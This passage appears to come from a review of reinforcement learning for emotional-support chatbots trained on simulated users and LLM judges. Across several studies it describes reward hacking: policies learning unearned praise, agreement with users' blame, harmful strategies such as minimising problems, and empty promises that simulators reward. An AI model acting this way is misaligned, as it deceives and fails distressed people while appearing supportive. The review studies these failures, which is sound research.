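A conversation can meet this threshold even when nine of the critic's ten answers to "Has the Patient's issue been solved?" are no. Nine answers of "No, but the Patient feels better" and one of "solved" average 0.55, and the paper's appendix requires an average above 0.5. The main text also counts an average of exactly 0.5 as a success, so under that rule a conversation can succeed when all ten answers are "No, but the Patient feels better".

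The penalty of 0.1 per turn, meant to discourage long conversations, also favours quick relief. In the invented example of Dana, suppose that reassuring her brings an average score of 0.55 at the second turn. Asking about the quarrel keeps the average below the threshold until the seventh turn, when it reaches 1.0 because she has worked out what to do. Ignoring the discount factor of 0.999, which barely matters here, the return for the first reply is −0.1 + 0.55 = 0.45 with reassurance and −0.6 + 1.0 = 0.40 with questions. Training would favour reassurance, although the critic gave the other conversation the highest possible score.

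### What the success rates measure

*DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) kept the four answers and their values but changed the planner. At each turn, a language model proposes four strategies, and a small network trained by Q-learning picks one. Another component labels the patient's emotion after each message and adds the labels to the planner's input. The table shows each system's success rate and average number of turns on the ESConv test cases. The DialogXpert figures are for its best version, which uses the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

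| System | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, an older and much smaller model | 75.4% | 5.31 |
| ChatGPT without a planner | 76.9% | 5.10 |
| PPDPP, imitation only | 73.1% | 5.24 |
| PPDPP | 84.6% | 4.56 |
| DialogXpert without reinforcement learning | 94.0% | 3.53 |
| DialogXpert | 98.8% | 2.31 |

In 130 test cases, reinforcement learning raised PPDPP's successes from 95 to 110. DialoGPT, which is built on GPT-2, succeeded in only two fewer cases than ChatGPT. A good measure of support would probably separate these two models more clearly. Surprisingly, a planner that imitated human supporters did slightly worse than ChatGPT with no planner. The crowdworkers it imitated may have chosen poor strategies, or the simulated patient may respond to different things than people do.

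The improvement in scores from PPDPP to DialogXpert is hard to interpret because most of it was present before any reinforcement learning. The simulated patients and critics also differed. ChatGPT played both roles for PPDPP, while one shared model played the supporter, the patient and the critic for DialogXpert. Rakib and colleagues' table repeats PPDPP's 2023 scores exactly. A simulated patient that improves more easily, or a more generous critic, could explain part of the gap.

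The short conversations are another reason for doubt. DialogXpert's average of 2.31 turns leaves little room to explore a problem, comfort someone and help them take action. Human supporters in ESConv wrote an average of 11.8 messages per conversation, according to *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*. Rakib and colleagues acknowledge that the critic sometimes ends ESConv conversations too early. Their mapping for ExTES, a larger set of support conversations, leaves out "better" and gives 0.5 to "the same", so the chatbot earns a positive reward when the patient feels no different. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used this mapping, the 97.8% success rate on ExTES means very little.

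This success rate is the share of simulated conversations in which the critic's answers cross the threshold within eight turns. It can show that one planner reaches the threshold more often than another with the same simulated patient and critic. But like SUPPORTER's scores, it can't reveal reward hacking, because the same critic supplied the training reward and determines success in the test.

### Human checks on simulated conversations

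Deng and colleagues compared the critic's answers with human labels on 50 simulated support conversations. The critic's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) was 93.4 with ten samples and 88.2 with one. So the critic judges these transcripts much as people do, although agreement with expert judges of support is a harder test. But if the simulated patient says too readily that she feels better, the reward will be wrong even when the critic and the human labellers agree.

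The check on the patient, played by ChatGPT, has a similar gap. Two annotators judged whether ChatGPT's messages or the human seekers' were more natural. In conversations of several turns, they chose ChatGPT's in 36% of comparisons and the humans' in 18%, and rated the rest as ties. This is good evidence that ChatGPT writes plausible messages, but nobody tested whether the patient it plays feels better after the same replies that help a real person.

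Three annotators also compared PPDPP's replies with those of three prompting-only methods. They preferred PPDPP overall each time, by 34% to 24%, 30% to 11% and 29% to 22%. They preferred one of the other methods, Ask-an-Expert, for comforting, by 27% to 14%, but PPDPP was far ahead on suggestions. These results support the system as a whole, but they don't show what the reward contributed, because none of the three methods was ChatGPT without a planner or PPDPP before reinforcement learning.

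Four annotators with backgrounds in computing compared DialogXpert with PPDPP on 20 ESConv conversations, with both systems using the same language model. They preferred DialogXpert overall by 51% to 41%, and at comforting by 52% to 45%. With so few conversations, margins of this size could easily be due to chance. The annotators preferred the older PPDPP in about two-fifths of cases, even though DialogXpert's 96.5% success rate with that language model suggests the task is nearly solved.

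### Strategies that suit the simulator

If a simulated patient responds especially well to certain strategies, a planner trained on it should learn to overuse them. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, tested this with four planners on emotional support, price negotiation and persuasion. They used two measures. *Preference bias* compares the strategies that suited each context with the ones the planner chose and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the results, so that higher values mean more lopsided preferences. *Entropy* measures how varied the choices were:

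$$E = -\sum_{s} p_s \log p_s$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of turns on which the planner used strategy $s$. A planner that always uses the same strategy has an entropy of 0. Low entropy isn't necessarily a fault, because a good planner should often repeat a strategy that is often right. The bias score is therefore more informative than entropy.

Each cell gives the bias and then the entropy for emotional support. The first row is for a language model choosing strategies without training.

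| Planner | GPT-4.1 | LLaMA-3-70B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 1.38 / 1.32 | 1.54 / 1.85 | 0.73 / 2.13 |
| PPDPP (reinforcement learning) | 1.61 / 1.28 | 1.95 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 1.62 |
| TRIP (reinforcement learning) | 1.80 / 1.20 | 2.16 / 0.87 | 1.28 / 1.36 |
| GDPZero (search) | 1.20 / 0.61 | 1.42 / 1.60 | 0.58 / 1.87 |
| DPDP (learned policy plus search) | 1.32 / 1.04 | 1.38 / 1.65 | 0.55 / 1.89 |

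With all three language models, PPDPP and TRIP were more biased than prompting alone. GDPZero and DPDP, which can simulate continuations before choosing a strategy, were less biased, although their choices were also less varied. So in emotional support, the extra bias seems to come from training on the simulated reward rather than from planning itself. PPDPP's most extreme result was in persuasion with GPT-4.1, where it used one strategy almost exclusively (its entropy was 0.26, compared with 2.08 for prompting).

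To find the source of the bias, Huang and colleagues ran 324 experiments that put the three language models in every combination of the supporter, user and critic roles. They then measured the similarity of the resulting strategy choices, where 1 means identical. In emotional support, changing the user's model reduced the similarity to between 0.1 and 0.3, while changing the supporter's model typically left it between 0.5 and 0.7. For the critic, they report a similarity of 0.8 in emotional support, which means that the choice of model hardly mattered, but they describe the effect as significant in their discussion.

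Planners trained with the same algorithm on the same cases learned very different strategies depending on which language model played the patient. This is a serious problem for training with simulated patients, because the strategies can't all be right for real people, and a success rate from simulation doesn't show which is closest.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues added harmful options to the list of strategies. For emotional support, these were minimising the problem, interrupting, confronting and directing. Over ten rounds of training with GPT-4.1, two planners chose such strategies more and more, and their success rates often rose as they did. Confronting someone isn't always bad support, though, because it is close to challenging, the counselling skill that Liu and colleagues left out of ESConv. Minimising a person's problem is harder to defend, and a reward that favours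 it is clearly misspecified.

Huang and colleagues tested one remedy, which earlier researchers had recommended. They gave the simulated users a variety of personalities and decision-making styles, but the bias rose in all 36 combinations of planner, language model and task. On the emotional-support task, the largest increase was from 1.20 to 2.17, for GDPZero with GPT-4.1. They report that the differences were not statistically significant, but because the bias rose every time, it is unlikely that personalities reduce it. They suspect that a personality makes a simulated user more predictable and so easier to exploit. They also suggest training simulators to resist the planner's strategies, or penalising planners that rely on too few strategies, but they tested neither.

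### Rewards closer to human data

Two years earlier, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, had noticed that language models without further training tend to play overly agreeable people. The researchers used more human data in both the simulation and the reward. GPT-3.5 reviewed finished ESConv conversations and suggested what the supporter should have said instead. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 100 real conversations then wrote the rest of the conversation from that point. Some continuations came from a model trained only on the quarter of conversations with the worst outcomes, so that the data included people who were hard to help.

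The reward was the predicted fall in the person's distress. The prompt contained ten real ESConv conversations with the help-seekers' own distress ratings before and after each one. GPT-3.5 then received a new conversation with its starting rating and predicted the final rating on the same scale of 1 to 5. In the paper's example, a student under pressure from their parents starts at 4 and GPT-3.5 predicts 2, for a reward of 2.

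The ten examples tie the numbers to what people reported, which PPDPP's four values don't do. But the prediction is still based on the text. In that example, the supporter tells the student "you're only little and you can do it", and the student thanks them warmly. A real person might have written the same thanks out of politeness. Hong and colleagues don't report how closely the predictions match ratings from real help-seekers.

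In a test of the trained agent with people, fifteen users talked to each of five agents three times, and the reward was the fall in the users' own negative emotion.

| Agent | Fall in negative emotion | Comforting (1–5) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with prompting | 1.2 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Imitation of the best ESConv conversations | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on conversations invented by GPT-3.5 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
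| Imitation of the best rewritten conversations | 1.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on real and rewritten conversations | 1.7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

Users found the two agents trained by reinforcement learning equally comforting, but they found the one that learned only from invented conversations much less helpful. Its transcripts show it offering sympathy and little else. One would expect this if simulated people are too easily satisfied by sympathy. The test was small, the scores varied widely between conversations, and users picked their problem from the types in ESConv, so it may not have been one they were struggling with. The test is still stronger evidence than a success rate, because people supplied the final ratings.

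The 2026 study of multiple strategies removes the seeker from the training reward altogether. Its starting point is that 17.7% of supporter messages in ESConv combine two or more strategies, while most systems allow only one. The reward compares the model's sequence of strategies with the human supporter's:

$$\text{LR} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to turn one sequence into the other}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

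If the human shared an experience, gave reassurance and then asked a question, a model that only reassures and asks is one edit away and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A reply in the wrong format scores 0. In the better of the study's two methods, the model writes one strategy and its text at a time, and gets another point for correctly deciding whether to stop. Reinforcement learning raised the share of messages with exactly the right strategies from 29.6% to 33.5%, but word overlap with the human messages (BLEU-4) fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.71. The reward checks only the strategy labels, so a model could carry out the right strategies badly and still score well.

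A planner can't raise this reward by pleasing a simulated patient, though it can learn the human supporters' weaknesses. The study then tests its models in full conversations with a simulated seeker and reports better support and more successful dialogues. Because the seeker's reactions didn't affect the training reward, this result is less open to reward hacking than PPDPP's success rate. Human annotators also ranked the conversations, but they could judge only how well each model supported a simulated seeker.

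## Simulated users that report an emotion score

PPDPP used a separate critic to judge whether the user felt better. In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), published by researchers at Tencent in July 2025, the simulated user keeps a running score of its own emotion, and the policy trains on that score. The simulated users come from SAGE, a system that many of the same researchers had built earlier that year to test chatbots.

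### How SAGE builds a user

A language model writes each simulated user in advance. It turns three sentences of everyday conversation and a personality trait into a persona with a name, an age, a job, hobbies and a way of speaking. It then writes a background story based on an event, such as wanting to break up with a partner. The story covers what happened, who is in conflict and what the person has already tried.

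Each user also has the goal of having a heart-to-heart talk and a hidden intention that they may hint at but must not reveal. The 500 training scenarios in *RLVER* use eight hidden intentions.

| What the user secretly wants | Training scenarios |
|---|---|
| To hear that they are not at fault | 66 |
| Guidance towards self-reflection and personal growth | 66 |
| A critical analysis of the problems behind the incident | 66 |
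| Deep empathy rather than simple comfort | 64 |
| An attentive listener | 63 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that helps with their current difficulties | 58 |
| Sincere praise for specific things they did | 57 |

The background story also lists which kinds of reply will raise or lower the user's emotion, given the hidden intention. The list always favours replies that give users what they want. That doesn't always mean agreement, since 132 of the 500 users want self-reflection or critical analysis. But the 66 users who want to hear that they are not at fault should respond well to hearing it, whether or not it is true.

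After each reply from the policy, SAGE prompts a language model twice. In the first call, the model considers what the reply was meant to express, whether it fits the simulated user's hidden intention, and what the user thinks and feels about it. The model then gives a change in emotion between −10 and +10, which SAGE adds to a score from 0 to 100. In the second call, the model uses this reasoning and the new emotional state to write the user's next message. The user says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and breaks off the conversation if it falls very low. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole dialogue.

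The term "emotion score" is a little misleading, because the prompt defines the score as "whether the character enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue". Even a perfect simulator would therefore measure something close to approval, not wellbeing. A user who liked the conversation could score 90 while being just as worried about their job as at the start.

### One dialogue through the loop

*RLVER* prints a conversation between its best model and a user who wants sincere praise and wants to feel that the other person is determined to support them. The paper doesn't give the emotion scores for this conversation, so the numbers here are invented.

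The user's emotion score starts at 40, and they say that their colleagues and boss were not keen on an idea they raised in a meeting. The policy sympathises and offers to listen. This is supportive but contains no praise, so suppose it earns +4, bringing the score to 44, which SAGE treats as neutral. The user adds that the boss cut them off and said the idea lacked depth. The policy answers that every new idea deserves a fair shot and that ignoring the user's perspective would be a loss for everyone, which earns +8. When the user asks what to do, the policy suggests speaking to the boss, presenting the idea again with better framing or taking time to rethink the approach, and earns +2. The user then admits that they still don't feel confident. The policy says that they showed guts and that speaking up was leadership. This is exactly what the user wanted to hear, so it earns +10 and brings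 the score to 64. If the conversation ended there, the whole dialogue would receive a reward of 0.64, including the practical suggestions that barely raised the score.

The policy never asks what the idea was. The boss may have been unfair, but the policy praises the user's professional judgement without evidence that it was sound. If the same user had secretly wanted a critical analysis, the praise would probably have earned less reward.

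The simulation also differs from how people use chatbots. The training prompt tells the policy that it is chatting with a friend, and the simulated user treats it as one. In the same scenario, a model trained without a thinking step suggests getting something to eat together, and later promises to be there clapping when the user presents the idea again. The simulated user replies that this kind of support means a lot, but a real person would know that a chatbot can't share a meal or attend a presentation.

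### What the training changed

The Tencent researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, with PPO and with GRPO. Some versions had to write out their reasoning before each reply and received no reward if the format was wrong. The score on the Sentient Benchmark, SAGE's test set of 100 new simulated users, is the average final emotion score. A conversation succeeds if its score reaches 100 and fails if it ends below 10. The last column gives the average score in everyday small talk with simulated users.

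| Model | Support score | Successes | Failures | Small-talk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

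This is a very large gain, and the best version still scored within two points of the original model on tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following.

Some of these scores may reflect the simulated users more than the models. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave structured, solution-focused replies, which can irritate someone who is upset. The simulated users probably react more strongly than people do, since three-quarters of real people seem unlikely to end up that unhappy with the conversation. Skill at emotional support also carried over only partly to small talk, where the best trained model scored 19 points below GPT-4o, although it matched GPT-4o on support.

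The researchers also built a stricter simulator, whose users never reveal their hidden intention and respond well only to replies that address it. On a fixed sample of replies, the standard users' emotion score rose 52.4% of the time and the strict users' score 33.1%. The scores below are for PPO.

| Training simulator | Thinking | Standard test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
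| Standard | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Strict | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Strict | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Models trained with strict users did worse even when tested on strict users. *RLVER* suggests that a weak policy rarely pleases a strict user, so it gets too little feedback to learn from. That seems right, and it is a reason to start with users who are fairly easy to please. But the table also shows the best model, unchanged, scoring about 20 points lower when the test users are harder to please. Its score with real people would depend on which simulator they resemble more, and the experiment has no human data to show which one that is.

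Training also changed how the models offered support. DeepSeek-V3, the language model that plays the users, labelled the strategies in each reply. Praise and a category called deep empathy became much more common, with deep empathy growing more than eightfold in the PPO model with thinking. Advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. Advice lowered users' emotion scores at the start of training but raised them later.

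*RLVER* presents this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. But 184 of the 500 training users secretly wanted advice or some form of analysis, so a policy that had learned to work out what each user needed would probably have offered more of both. A simpler explanation is that praise and empathy were usually enough, because the standard users could respond well to general encouragement even when it didn't address their goal. The deep empathy category also includes agreeing with the user's view by claiming to feel the same way, so its growth may partly reflect more agreement.

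### Can anyone verify the reward?

The term "verifiable reward" comes from fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. With an emotion score, developers can check only the reasoning behind each change. For example, they might find that a score fell because the simulated user wanted praise and received a list of suggestions. This makes a strange score easier to investigate than one from a reward model that outputs only a number. However, the same language model produces both the reasoning and the score, and the user is fictional, so developers can't trace the score to anything a real person felt.

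*RLVER* reports, without giving figures, that SAGE's final emotion scores correlate strongly with empathy ratings of individual messages and with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship. Such correlations would suggest that the scores can be used to distinguish more empathetic chatbots from less empathetic ones, which was SAGE's original purpose. Using the scores as a reward is more demanding, because training reinforces whatever raises them, empathetic or not. The bot-sentiment reward of 2020 had also passed a correlation check before it produced the lowest-rated bot.

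*RLVER* argues on two grounds that its policies don't exploit the reward. The first is that the simulated users vary widely, so no single trick should please them all. Huang and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, since adding varied personalities to their simulated users made planners' strategies more lopsided. The second is reply length. During PPO training, the model with thinking at first wrote shorter replies than the one without, and its replies grew longer only after its emotion score had passed the other model's. This makes it unlikely that the policy just learned to write more. But unearned praise and agreement seem more likely exploits, and neither requires a long reply.

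The benchmark can't rule out these exploits because DeepSeek-V3 simulates the user by default in both training and testing. The test users have new personas and problems, but if DeepSeek-V3's simulated users respond too readily to praise in training, they will do so in testing too.

*Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy agreeing too much with a user. The simulated user is a 23-year-old illustrator who is angry with her partner for dismissing her work. She secretly wants recognition as an artist and help in thinking about what she expects from the relationship. A model trained with the method from *RLVER* insulted her partner and told her that she was right and that he had chosen to ignore her. Her emotion score fell from 40 to 10. With the untrained model, which gave generic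 advice, her score ended at 45. With the model trained using Wei and colleagues' own method, which recognised how much her work meant to her, it ended at 98.

This is a single example, chosen by researchers with a competing method, and the model was their own retraining on Qwen3-8B, not Tencent's. The reward also worked here, because the simulator penalised the hostile reply, so training on this conversation would have discouraged such replies. The policy may have picked up the habit from other simulated users, since agreement is the right answer for those who want to hear that they are not at fault. The same reply might have raised the illustrator's score if she had been one of them.

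### Credit for individual replies

Later methods try to solve the credit-assignment problem left by a single final score. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simulated user's state after every turn. The benchmark has 2,009 training scenarios and 213 test scenarios of four types. In *support* scenes, the user is distressed by something outside the conversation. In *defense* scenes, the user pressures the model to do something it should refuse. *Repair* scenes begin after the model has made a mistake, and in *charm* scenes the model has to build rapport with a stranger.

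The simulator tracks two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the model. Each scenario has a starting point, a realistic target and a point of breakdown for both numbers. For a final value $x$, the score on one scale is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{start}}} & \text{if the user has improved} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{breakdown}} - x_{\text{start}}} & \text{if the user has got worse} \end{cases}$$

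with limits at −1 and +1. The outcome reward averages the two scales. Suppose negative emotion starts at 80, with a target of 30 and breakdown at 100. Ending at 55 scores +0.5 and ending at 90 scores −0.5, so ten points of worsening cost as much as 25 points of improvement earn.

Zhu and colleagues also score each reply by the change it brings:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{-\Delta a_t}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\Delta b_t}{100}$$

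Here $\Delta a_t$ is the change in negative emotion and $\Delta b_t$ is the change in the relationship. They combine this with the usual GRPO advantage for the whole conversation, $A$:

$$A_t = A + 15\,(p_t - \bar p)$$

where $\bar p$ is the conversation's average $p_t$. Suppose three replies have values of 0.04, −0.04 and 0.06, so that the average is 0.02. If the conversation's own advantage is +0.5, the replies end up with +0.8, −0.4 and +1.1. Training discourages the second reply even though the conversation went well. Subtracting the average means that the extra terms sum to zero, so they move credit between replies without changing the conversation's total.

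In the main test, Qwen3-8B's average score, multiplied by 100, rose from −22.4 to +22.4. It reached only −4.9 without the per-turn term and +10.0 without subtracting the average. The method clearly helps the policy learn from its simulator, but the per-turn term depends only on the user's immediate reaction. In the earlier example, Dana's mood dipped after gentle disagreement and then recovered, so the reply that disagreed would get the least credit even if it had made the recovery possible.

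One of the defense scenes shows another limit of simulated reactions. A customer demands a refund 35 days after a purchase, but the policy allows only 14. The untrained model repeats the rule, and the customer gets angrier. The trained model asks what went wrong, then promises to log a request for the missing feature and apply a credit for the wasted time. The customer accepts, and the reward rises from −0.81 to +0.38. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a concrete fix within the policy, and it is a much better conversation. But the simulation ends before the customer could find out whether the credit arrived, so an empty promise would have earned the same reward.

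Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MAPO*, which they later retitled *MICA*, track what the user still needs. A judge model places the user at a point with three coordinates, roughly for the need to be understood, the need to be comforted and the need for help in moving forward. A user with no unmet needs is at the origin. After each reply, the judge changes every coordinate by less than 2 in either direction. The distance from the origin is

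$$\phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}$$

Zhang and colleagues reward the reduction in the user's distance from the origin, $\phi_{t-1} - \phi_t$. They don't use $-\phi_t$ because the distance after a reply depends mostly on where the user was before it. In an invented example, a poor reply moves a calm user from (1, 2, 2) to (2, 3, 3), and a good reply moves a distressed user from (6, 6, 7) to (5, 5, 6). Rewarding $-\phi_t$ would score the poor reply higher, while rewarding the reduction scores the good reply higher.

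| Reply | Distance before | Distance after | Absolute reward | Reward for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reply to a calm user | 3.0 | 4.7 | −4.7 | −1.7 |
| Good reply to a distressed user | 11.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 | +1.7 |

The absolute reward ranks the poor reply higher because the calm user is still closer to the origin. This also happens within a single conversation, where a careless reply after several good ones can outscore an excellent reply after several bad ones.

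Rewarding the change also prevents a policy from gaining reward by upsetting the user and then comforting them. Without discounting, the changes over a conversation add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so upsetting the user by one unit and then comforting them by one unit earns nothing. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Zhang and colleagues use, it loses 0.05. The sentiment-transition reward of 2019 would have rewarded this behaviour.

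*MICA*'s training gives equal weight to a reply's immediate reward and its discounted return, so it can credit Dana's disagreeing reply with some of the later recovery. In its own training environment, EMPA, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 15.7 to 58.2, while GRPO with the same changes added into one total reached 28.2. The MICA-trained model gained only 2.7 points on EmoBench and 1.3 on EQ-Bench, two separate tests of emotional intelligence. Those tests don't involve long conversations, so they may not measure everything the model learned, but the small gains are little evidence of a broad improvement in understanding people.

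### Different simulators, different results

If these policies have learned to support people, their scores should stay high when a different language model plays the user. Zhu and colleagues trained their policies with Qwen3-Max as the simulator and tested them again with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The smaller model's gain fell only from 44.8 points to 40.3. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, had its gain fall from 25.3 points to 13.1, so about half of its improvement was specific to the training simulator. The smaller model's score dropped most in support and charm scenes, where success depends more on judgements of warmth.

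Each simulator also favoured its own model. Among 15 chatbots, Qwen3-Max ranked third when it also played the simulated user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max. The two simulators ranked the other chatbots in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93), so they measure something in common, but a policy trained on one simulator's scores could still learn that simulator's biases.

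Even SAGE's own test can give the same model very different scores in different studies. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 16.3 in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and 53.87 in Wei and colleagues'. That gap is larger than the improvement either team achieved on the test, so SAGE scores are comparable only within a study.

Wei and colleagues tested the same models in several ways, which makes their work useful for comparison. Their method changes which simulated users the chatbot practises with. They combine each scenario with one of 24 styles of behaviour, which vary in how readily the user opens up, how intense their emotions are and how much they trust the chatbot. A controller tracks how often conversations with each kind of user reach a target score. It gives top priority to users with whom the chatbot succeeds half the time and much less to those with whom it succeeds 90% of the time,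 because the chatbot learns more from a mixture of successes and failures. The simulator stays fixed, because otherwise scores could rise simply because the users had become easier to please.

The table's second row is the method from *RLVER*, and the third adds the 24 styles but picks them at random. The EIBench column covers only support scenes, with Qwen3-Max simulating the user. The last column gives the average rating from three people who read the conversations without knowing which model produced them.

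| Model | SAGE (0 to 100) | EIBench support (−100 to 100) | Human rating (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 53.9 | −43.3 | 2.3 |
| Emotion reward | 72.0 | −34.3 | 3.0 |
| Emotion reward, 24 styles at random | 69.4 | −75.2 | 2.7 |
| Full dual-loop method | 79.2 | −27.6 | 3.5 |

The human ratings support training on emotion scores. All three trained models scored higher than the original, in the same order as on SAGE. The best model leaves SAGE's users at 79 out of 100 on average, but on EIBench its average with the distressed users simulated by Qwen3-Max is below zero, so setbacks outweighed improvements. This gap is partly due to EIBench being a harsher test. Its scale deducts heavily for small setbacks, and its simulated users are prompted not to accept apologies or solutions too quickly.

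The model in the third row looks like a clear case of reward hacking by the usual test, because its SAGE score rose by about 16 points while its EIBench score fell by 32. Yet the human raters preferred its conversations to the original model's. They may have noticed real improvements that the users simulated by Qwen3-Max did not respond to, or grateful messages from the simulated users may have made the replies look better than they were. The table can't separate these explanations, but it shows how much the verdict on a chatbot can depend on which model plays the user.

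To check whether their results depended on one language model, Zhang and colleagues also trained with three different judges. The resulting EMPA scores differed by at most 2.7 points, which suggests that the choice of judge mattered little. However, they used the same model to play the user throughout, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments on emotional support, the choice of the model playing the user mattered far more.

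### Tests with people

In the largest human test in these studies, Zhu and colleagues had 42 annotators each take the role of the simulated user, talk to two anonymous chatbots side by side and choose the one that handled the situation better. Over 4,416 comparisons, the annotators' ranking of the chatbots had a correlation of 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. This is decent evidence that simulated users can rank existing chatbots roughly as people do. However, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash came first and second with people but only fourth and eighth with Qwen3-Max. Zhu and colleagues think annotators liked how these models placed themselves on the user's side, with phrases such as "let's figure this out together".

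But the comparison covered 15 existing models, not the ones Zhu and colleagues had trained on the simulator's scores. A simulator that ranks ordinary chatbots well may still misjudge one trained to raise its scores. Wei and colleagues' raters did judge trained models, but only by reading their conversations with simulated users. The main results for *RLVER* and *MICA* come from simulated users, written tests and language-model judges.

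No trained model in these evaluations talks to a person about that person's own problem. Training on real users would be harder still, because they don't report an emotion score or three coordinates of need after every message. Zhang and colleagues call their method's reliance on such frequent feedback a key limitation.

Hong and colleagues came closer to providing the missing evidence with a small test in which people rated their own emotions. They found that an agent comforted users without helping them much. Policies that learn to give simulated users plenty of praise and little advice could have the same weakness, and a similarly small test could check for it.

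## Language-model judges of empathy, tested against experts and used in training

Most of the studies so far use a language model to judge conversations, either as the reward or as a check on the trained policy. Its judgments may differ from those of people who know what good support looks like. They may also match on ordinary conversations but become less accurate during training, because the policy's replies shift toward what scores well.

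### Agreement with experts

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models answered the same 21 questions about 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. The questions came from four frameworks. Empathetic Dialogues has one question about empathy in general and two about relevance and fluency. EPITOME has three, on warmth, exploration and understanding. Perceived Empathy has nine overlapping questions, such as how understood or cared for the person would feel. Lend an Ear has six, on three good habits, such as encouraging someone to say more, and three faults, such as dismissing their emotions.

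The study's main measure is weighted kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The three language models gave similar ratings, so Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for most comparisons. The table shows some of the questions and the median over all 21.

| Question | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
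|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Feeling understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Empathy, as a single question | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

(The study's discussion gives the crowdworkers' median as 0.20, but its detailed results support 0.33.)

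Gemini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favors Gemini, because its ratings were compared with the median of three experts, which varies less than a single expert's rating. Gemini did best when the text contained a clear sign, such as a question or a piece of advice. It did worst at judging whether a response dismissed emotions, although the experts agreed with each other moderately well on this. A chatbot trained with this judge might often be rewarded for asking questions but rarely penalized for dismissing someone's feelings.

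Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the same response validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. So an LLM judge may well match experts better than crowdworkers do.

Matching experts may not be the right aim. On six of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, crowdworkers agreed more closely than experts did with the people who had asked for support (median kappas of 0.33 and 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have raised the ratings of both crowdworkers and support-seekers, which would make their ratings similar without any shared insight. Either way, a judge that copies experts may be a poor guide to how a person felt about a reply, and none of these ratings measure wellbeing.

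What a judge is asked to rate also matters. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, distinguished comfort from endorsement, meaning agreement with the user's account of who or what is to blame. They collected about 9,000 replies from GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. Telling the model to act as a close friend increased both comfort and endorsement, while telling it to act as a therapist increased comfort but reduced endorsement. Lay raters found the two styles about equally helpful and noticed only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified. Two LLM judges agreed substantially with the clinical ratings. In the invented example of Dana, a judge given these criteria could probably tell that "you had every right to do it" is an endorsement, while a judge asked only about empathy might just reward its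 warmth.

Agreement among several language models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two clinicians and three language models rated 330 short case descriptions. For one group of descriptions, agreement among all five raters on an item about threat fell to 0.10, while the three models still agreed with each other almost perfectly. A language model can also agree well with people. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a model rating an AI counsellor had weighted kappas of 0.77 and 0.88 with two human raters, who reached only 0.68 with each other. Developers therefore need to check a judge against people on each new task, even when several models agree.

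### Judging a course of therapy

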